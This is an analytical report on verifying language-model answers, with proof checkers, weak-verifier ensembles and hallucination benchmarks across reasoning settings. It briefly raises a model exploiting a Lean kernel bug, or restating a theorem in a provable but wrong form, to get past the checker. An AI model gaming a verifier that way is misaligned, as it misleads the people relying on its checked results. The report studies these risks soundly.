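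How often two models share an error also depends on the kind of question. An open question has far more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice one, so two models make the same error less often. Tan and colleagues, for example, found a 9.6% overlap between the errors of a Llama and a Qwen model. However, a model may accept a wrong answer it would not have produced itself, so the overlap does not measure how often one model would approve the other's errors.

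If the verifier shares the model's beliefs and so accepts half of the wrong answers instead of 5%, its acceptance is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. When the model is right 30% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 89% to 45%. When the model is right 1% of the time, that share falls from 16% to about 2%.

Dependence between attempts can keep the risk from growing. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and the verifier always reaches the same verdict on the same answer. If the verifier rejects the answer once, it will reject it in all 100 attempts. If the verifier accepts it, the system releases it on the first attempt and stops sampling. In the invented example, the chance of an error on an impossible question would then stay at 5% instead of rising above 99%. The risk grows only if the model produces new wrong answers or the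 verifier changes its verdict on an old one. An operator can reduce the risk by recording rejected answers and not submitting them again, but a model guessing an unknown birthday can still produce 364 different wrong dates.

### Combining weak verifiers

If one verifier is unreliable, a system can use several. When their mistakes are independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds again:

odds after = odds before × (s₁ / f₁) × (s₂ / f₂) × (s₃ / f₃).

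A weak verifier might accept 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, making it four times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. If a model is right 1% of the time, an answer accepted by one such verifier has about a 4% chance of being right. An answer accepted by three independent verifiers of this kind has a 39% chance, because each acceptance multiplies the odds by 4, raising them from 1:99 to 64:99. Requiring all three to accept an answer would reject about half of the right answers but more than 99% of the wrong ones.

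Now suppose that 10% of wrong answers are convincing enough to fool every verifier, while the verifiers still judge the remaining answers independently. Each verifier still accepts 20% of wrong answers overall, so testing them one at a time would show no change. But all three together now accept about 10% of wrong answers, and the chance that a unanimously accepted answer is right falls from 39% to 5%, which is hardly better than with one verifier.

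*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines weak verifiers and gives more weight to those that seem more reliable. The researchers fitted curves of accuracy against the number of sampled answers. On college-level exam questions with 8-billion-parameter models, Weaver's curve levels off at about 84%, compared with 72% for taking the most common answer. A perfect verifier would reach 99%. The extra weighting did not help on a harder exam set, where Weaver's curve levels off at 69%, slightly below the 72% for a simple combination of the same kind of verifiers.

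These limits are extrapolations, and the 99% overstates the model's ability, because 20 random guesses among four options will include the right one more than 99% of the time. Still, the difference between 72% and 84% supports the claim that combined verifiers can find right answers that voting misses.

These results are weaker evidence about confident errors, because the curves measure right answers, not how often the system declines when every sampled answer is wrong. Choosing the best of several answers always produces an answer, even if none is right. To reduce errors outside the model's competence, the system also needs a minimum score below which it abstains, and that score has to remain meaningful on new subjects. A verifier weighted heavily for chemistry exams may need a low weight for case law. The exam results do not test whether the combined score works on new subjects, and it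 could fail there in the same way that many probes of a model's internal state failed on new question sets.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Stroebl and colleagues single out proof checkers as verifiers that do not accept wrong answers. Lean, one of the most widely used, is a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel therefore rejects clever but mistaken arguments that a language model might accept.

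With such a verifier, f is 0, so a model that cannot prove a theorem can try a million times without releasing a false proof. When its budget runs out, the system abstains. The limit that Stroebl and colleagues found for unit tests therefore does not apply, and extra computation can only add right answers.

The kernel is a program, so it can contain bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that a model told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner had not seen a model do this unless someone had asked it to.

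The remedy is to use several checkers, and there is better reason to think these are independent than there is for language models. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean comes with four additional kernels. Claude, supervised by Breitner, wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself, but not in the software that runs it. Breitner therefore had an AI system translate con-leche into another programming language, so that a single bug in the underlying software would be very unlikely to affect both versions. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge published in November 2026.

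### Matching the statement to the question

A checked proof establishes the formal statement written in code, which may not be the statement people have in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The faulty version uses natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but will not accept any proof of it. Lean would accept a proof that the statement is false, which a careless reader could mistake for a disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

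A mistake in the other direction can make a theorem too easy to prove. If the code accidentally required n to be both above 3 and below 3, no such n would exist, and any claim about it would count as true. The kernel would accept a correct proof, but the theorem would be worthless because it applied to no number.

An expert can check some short statements by eye, but others depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Xena reports that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine the meaning of the theorem classifying finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. Xena's writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional cases in that classification.

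These mismatches could bring back the problem with repeated attempts. Suppose a model cannot prove a theorem but writes a new formal version of it on every attempt, and 1% of the attempts contain a misstatement that the model can prove. After 100 attempts, there is a 63% chance that the verifier has accepted at least one proof of a wrong statement. If a person checks the statement once and keeps it fixed, the chance returns to zero.

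The same gap exists in everyday questions. A checker could confirm the arithmetic behind the dog's dose but could not detect that the owner never gave the dog's weight. It also could not confirm a birthday by logic alone. A verifier for facts like these needs a source of information, such as a search tool or the Licensing Oracle's store of facts.

### The October 2026 manuscripts

OpenAI's recent release of research mathematics is a large-scale example of checked and unchecked answers. On 6 October 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the results cover about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372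 problems fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI had included a note in the release warning that results without a formal version might contain errors.

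About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and Xena confirms that the three withdrawn papers had none. This is weak evidence that proof checking prevents errors, because all three would have fallen among the unchecked papers about 17% of the time even if withdrawals had nothing to do with Lean. The three papers shared a single error, so the better figure is about 55%. The case for proof checkers still rests mainly on how they work.

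The three withdrawals in 722 are also not an estimate of the error rate, because mathematicians had only a day to look for errors. Leech and colleagues counted 14 other papers that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics.

When a paper comes with Lean code, a computer has not necessarily checked its main result. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, roughly 13%, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI described the code only as formal versions of many of the proofs and promised to add more.

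According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the papers have a complete formal proof. In October, the remaining question for these papers was whether the formal statements matched the original problems, which nobody had confirmed systematically. In mid-November, Xena said this check was still unfinished for many papers, though it had no reason to expect failures. The most important results may be among the easiest to check. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

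OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, does not explain how the company separated the results it published from the failures. It cannot have required Lean to accept every proof, because more than half of the papers had no Lean code. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports the company's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Only ten results came with prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) objected that readers could not tell whether the model had written each proof in one attempt or had revised it in response to Lean.

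The published papers are consistent with two explanations for the low number of withdrawals. The model may have reported failure itself on the other 3,600 or so problems, which would make it remarkably good at detecting its own failures. Or it may have produced confident but wrong proofs for most of them, which people or other programs then filtered out, in which case the low number reflects the filter.

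### What each verifier costs

If judging one answer takes v times as much computation as producing it, then

compute multiple = average number of attempts × (1 + v).

The value of v depends mainly on the kind of verifier. The table assumes that each language-model verifier uses as much computation as the model it judges. A short verdict from a small model would take much less computation, and long reasoning about a short answer would take more.

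| Verifier | v | Compute multiple, one attempt | Compute multiple, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests that already exist | about 0 | about 1 | about 20 |
| One language model | 1 | 2 | 40 |
| Three language models | 3 | 4 | 80 |
| Proof checker, for proofs already written in Lean | usually about 0 | about 1 | about 20 |

In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the best limit was two attempts, and the system used 1.3 attempts per question on average. With a language model as the verifier, this takes about 2.6 times the compute of one ordinary answer. If a right answer is worth ten cents, the score of 684 units is worth about 6.8 cents per question, so the system makes money if one ordinary answer costs less than about 2.6 cents. Without the verifier, the operator would have had to abstain on every question, because answering scored below zero.

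Checking a formal proof usually takes little computation. De Moura reports that con-leche checks the whole of Lean's standard mathematical library in about 100 seconds using eight processor threads. Very large proofs are an exception. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the mathematician behind Xena ran out of memory trying to check it on an ordinary machine. Checking it took a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

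The larger expense is finding the proof and writing it in a form that Lean can read. OpenAI said each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. That covers only the successes. The model attempted about 4,000 problems to get 372 results, or nearly 11 problems for each one it made progress on. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each published result took about $1,100 to $11,000 of computation. This may be worth paying to settle an open problem in mathematics, but few everyday questions could justify it, and most of them have no formal statement to prove.

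## Current leading models at different reasoning settings

The leading public models in late 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. Anyone who uses one can pay for a higher reasoning setting. The settings run from low to high, and some models also offer extra-high or maximum. Comparing one model at two settings keeps its parameters fixed, so any change in its errors comes from the extra computation or from chance.

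### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, v1.1, which has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software engineering and the humanities. Another model grades each reply as right, wrong, partial or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds.

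The test's "hallucination rate" is the guess rate, with partial answers counted alongside abstentions.

Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the highest net scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 64, 65 and 67. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score, and the remaining rows of the table are calculated from it.

| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | Extra-high | Maximum |
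|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 77% | 78% | 79% |
| Wrong answers | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Partial answers and abstentions | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Error rate when answering | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| Guess rate | 57% | 59% | 57% |

Because the published scores are whole numbers, the wrong-answer share could be off by one point in either direction and the guess rate by about six points. The safest reading is that going from high to maximum reasoning added about two right answers per 100 questions and made little difference to how often the model guessed. Artificial Analysis ran each question once per setting, so chance could explain part of the gain.

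If the gain is real, it is worth very little on ordinary questions. When a right answer earns 1 unit and a wrong answer loses 4, two more right answers and one fewer wrong answer per 100 questions add 6 units. If a right answer is worth ten cents, that is 0.6 cents per question, enough for 120 output tokens at the price of Fable 5.1, the previous version.

Artificial Analysis tests Fable with a fallback that passes some questions to a different Claude model, so Fable's scores also include some of that model's answers. For Fable 5, released in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the fallback was used on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions.

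The lowest guess rate on the current version is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high. Carbon may still be worse than Fable 5.2 for some purposes. Its accuracy at medium effort cannot be much above 65%, because with a 4% guess rate, a higher accuracy would have put its net score in the top three. If it answers 50% of questions correctly, it gets 2% wrong and abstains on or partly answers the other 48%. It would then score 48 to Fable's 67 at maximum effort with a penalty of 1, and 42 to Fable's 31 with a penalty of 4. The two would be level at a penalty of about 2.9.

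The third-lowest guess rate in the ranking is 8%, so Carbon's guess rate at any other ranked setting must be at least that high. If Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon at other settings, as it did with Fable, switching to any of them at least roughly doubles its guess rate. The ranking does not show whether more or less reasoning causes the increase.

The guess rate also counts towards the company's Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the guess rate another 5%. This gives developers a reason to reward abstention, which most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed did not, but the formula can also give a higher score for abstaining than for answering correctly. For a model with Fable 5.2's results at maximum effort, replacing one wrong answer per 100 questions with a right one adds 0.21 points to the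 index, while replacing it with an abstention adds 0.24. Replacing an abstention with a right answer lowers the index by 0.04, because having fewer abstentions raises the guess rate.

### Training or reasoning

When the test began in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest guess rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports the rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another. GPT-5 at high effort and Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed about three times as often. All but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net scores were only slightly above zero.

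The 28% and 4% figures, a year apart, come from different versions of the test, so the drop does not necessarily show rapid progress. The original had 6,000 questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had published, corrected some others and added new ones. It says scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Removing questions that a model answered correctly lowers its accuracy but not its guess rate, which is calculated without correct answers. The new and corrected questions could raise or lower the guess rate.

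The lowest guess rate is also a poor measure of progress because a model that can answer few questions correctly can achieve it by declining the rest. On the original version, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model without reasoning, eventually set the record, at 1% according to Artificial Analysis. On the current version, another very small model, LFM3-1.7B, is third at 8%.

Comparing successive models on the original questions is more informative. The wrong-answer shares and guess rates below are again calculated from published accuracy and net scores.

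| Original version | Right | Wrong | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, high effort | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 67% | 24% | 73% |

The share of wrong answers fell by almost half between the older and newer Gemini models, while accuracy hardly changed. The newer model abstained more often, either because it had learned to or because it now did so by default. OpenAI's models changed in a similar way. At maximum effort, the guess rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Astra also used fewer tokens than Sol across the Intelligence Index, so longer reasoning probably does not explain the drop.

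Changing the setting of a single model had smaller effects. In figures from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5's accuracy was 56% at high effort and 57% at extra-high, and GPT-6 Astra's net score was 44 at high and 43 at extra-high. The effect was larger when the comparison started from a lower setting. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 47.1% of questions correctly at low effort and 55.9% at high. This fits the earlier results on obscure facts, where a modest amount of reasoning improved recall and further reasoning added little.

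Training therefore probably accounts for most of the fall in guessing between these models, but it does not always reduce guessing. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 led the Intelligence Index at the time but had a guess rate of 50%, 14 points higher than that of an earlier Opus model.

The hallucination rate OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra is far below 51%, and it changed on the day of the launch. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. The rate was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% in a copy made about two hours after the last of those. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. A low hallucination rate reported by a developer can be consistent with a high guess rate, because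 the two may have different denominators. For example, a model that answers 95% of questions correctly, answers 2% wrongly and declines to answer 3% has a wrong-answer share of 2% and a guess rate of 40% (2% out of the 5% it did not answer correctly).

### The price of a higher setting

Most published costs for reasoning settings are for the whole Intelligence Index, whose tasks include long coding and office projects. They show how steeply the cost rises with effort, but not what a short factual answer costs. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported $2.72 per task at extra-high effort and $3.76 at maximum. Output tokens varied 11-fold between the lowest and highest settings. Cost varied less, partly because reading the input costs money at every setting.

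On a newer edition of the index, Fable 5.1 cost $4.47 per task at low effort and up to 2.9 times as much at other settings, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. It scored highest at extra-high effort, so maximum effort brought no further improvement. How much a model spends at a setting called "maximum" depends heavily on its developer. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task at maximum effort, against $7.63 for Fable 5.1 in the same comparison, and reached the same score with about a third of the output tokens.

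### Errors in simulated worlds

Errors in a factual test's answer key make its results less reliable. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about simulated worlds, where a program has the complete state and can work out every answer. One part of the test uses a gridworld, a small map with objects, doors, fire and flooding. Its 839 questions cover what is visible, what the model was shown earlier, and what would happen after an action. They also include a group for which the correct answer can be that there isn't enough information to tell.

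Reasoning hardly changed GPT-5.5's gridworld error rate, which was 4.8% with no reasoning, 5.0% at medium effort and 4.8% at high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose slightly, from 7.2% with no reasoning to 7.7% at medium and 8.1% at maximum. The table shows where the changes occurred for two Claude models and adds results from the test's chess questions.

| Error rate, no reasoning → medium effort | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
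|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, all questions | 7.2% → 7.7% | 5.9% → 6.4% |
| Reading what is visible | 2.8% → 1.1% | 3.7% → 1.7% |
| Predicting the effects of actions | 19.7% → 24.0% | 20.1% → 25.2% |
| Judging whether information is missing | 1.1% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 3.4% |
| Chess, all questions | 39.7% → 19.8% | 33.3% → 24.7% |
| Predicting the effects of chess moves | 49.0% → 44.0% | 50.0% → 48.0% |

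With reasoning, both models read the map more accurately but predicted the effects of actions less accurately. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent intermediate states. The chess results are evidence against this as a general rule. GPT-5.5's error rate on questions about hypothetical moves fell from 43% with no reasoning to 1% at medium effort. Its error rate on all chess questions fell from 48.3% to 0.3%, the largest improvement from reasoning in the study.

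The rules may explain the difference. Chess has fixed rules that appear throughout the training data, so a model that can reason at length can follow a line of moves exactly. The gridworld has unfamiliar mechanics, and some levels include notices that contradict what the model can observe. On one level, Opus 4.6 made more errors with an accurate notice (42.0%) than with none (28.4%), so written rules can interfere even when they are true.

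The gridworld provides little evidence about whether reasoning improves abstention in the strongest models, because they were already close to perfect. On the questions about missing information, GPT-5.5's error rate was 0.1% and Sonnet's was 1.1%.

The third part of HalluWorld is much harder. The model reads a long record of commands and their output from a software project, then answers questions about the state of the files and programs. Here reasoning reduced errors overall. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 13.6% with no reasoning to 5.1% at low effort, and was 5.9% at medium. Sonnet's fell from 20.8% with no reasoning to 13.8% at maximum effort, and it fell on every type of question.

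When the right response was "cannot determine", however, GPT-5.5 gave a definite answer or another wrong one 23.1% of the time at medium effort, and Sonnet did so 36.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 made more errors on these questions at low, medium and extra-high effort than with no reasoning, but it made the fewest at high effort, 15.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly interferes with abstention, but the evidence for that is thin. The percentages fit a set of 108 questions, so only eight answers separate GPT-5.5's medium and high settings, and Sonnet abstained more reliably with more reasoning.

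### Simple questions about text and pictures

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions form 136 families of four similar questions, and 316 questions include an image. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong, so the error rates are higher than they would be on a random selection of easy questions.

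Each model answered every question six times without tools. The main measure is consistency, the chance that a model would be right in all 16 attempts if it answered each question in a family four times. If c of the six recorded answers to a question are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from n. Five right answers out of six give 5/15, or 33%. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so a single mistake in 24 recorded answers can lower it from 100% to 33%. This makes the measure far more sensitive than accuracy to occasional errors.

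The table compares the low setting with the highest one tested for the leading models.

| Model | Reasoning tokens per question | Accuracy, all questions | Consistency, mathematics and symbols | Consistency, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 94.9% → 97.8% | 57.2% → 98.3% | 83.7% → 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 → 2,951 | 91.0% → 93.4% | 77.7% → 83.3% | 58.3% → 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 90.9% → 95.6% | 55.1% → 97.5% | 66.8% → 69.9% |
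| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 → 1,838 | 88.7% → 94.1% | 47.8% → 87.0% | 66.9% → 66.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 → 9,852 | 96.9% → 96.8% | 95.8% → 97.5% | 81.8% → 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 601 → 13,775 | 92.9% → 92.5% | 85.5% → 93.3% | 62.1% → 47.9% |

In this test, higher accuracy nearly always means fewer confident errors. Across the 18 models at their highest settings, 95% of failed attempts were wrong answers, and the model declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of those. Longer reasoning therefore reduced confident errors for Astra, Fable, Carbon and Argon. It did not help Neon or Hydrogen overall, perhaps because both already used hundreds of tokens at their low setting.

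For each additional right answer, Astra used about 6,600 more reasoning tokens, Fable about 118,000 and Carbon about 140,000. Developers count tokens differently, so these figures are only rough guides. At Fable 5.1's output price of $50 per million tokens, 118,000 tokens cost $5.90. If a right answer earns 1 unit and a wrong answer loses 4, turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth 5 units. Fable's highest setting would therefore pay for itself on such questions if a right answer were worth more than about $1.18.

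Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Averaged over the 18 models, it raised consistency by 28.5 percentage points on following constraints, such as a ban on certain words, but by only 1.9 points on counting objects in an image. Visual mistakes, most often misjudged positions or miscounted objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers at the highest settings. This is probably partly because reasoning in words relies on what the model has already extracted from the picture. For example, a model that has missed a key hidden behind others on a ring will not find it by recounting the keys it saw.

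Asking a model the same question again would catch only some of these errors, because on average about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts. The rest came from questions it sometimes answered correctly. Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. For example, 15 of the 18 models made errors on one question about spatial relationships, although they rarely failed on the three similar questions in its family.

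### Questions beyond the competence boundary

*Humanity's First Exam* mostly tests reliability within the models' competence. The answers are available from the question or picture, and even the weaker models solved at least one question in nearly every family. The questions closest to the limit of that competence are about things that did not happen or do not exist. There are 12 of these, in three families. Higher effort raised the models' average consistency on them by 19.6 percentage points, which suggests that reasoning can help a model reject a false premise, but three families are too few to show how far this extends. People find such questions difficult too. In the human trial that Kelly and colleagues ran before the final selection, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never took place.

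AA-Omniscience comes closest to testing missing knowledge, because its questions are difficult and a model can abstain without losing points. But a model may answer wrongly because it failed to recall a fact it had stored, in which case more reasoning could help. The software questions in HalluWorld come closest to testing missing information, since their "cannot determine" cases have no definite answer at any reasoning setting. These questions also resemble ordinary work with an AI agent, where the record is long and nobody has marked what it leaves out.
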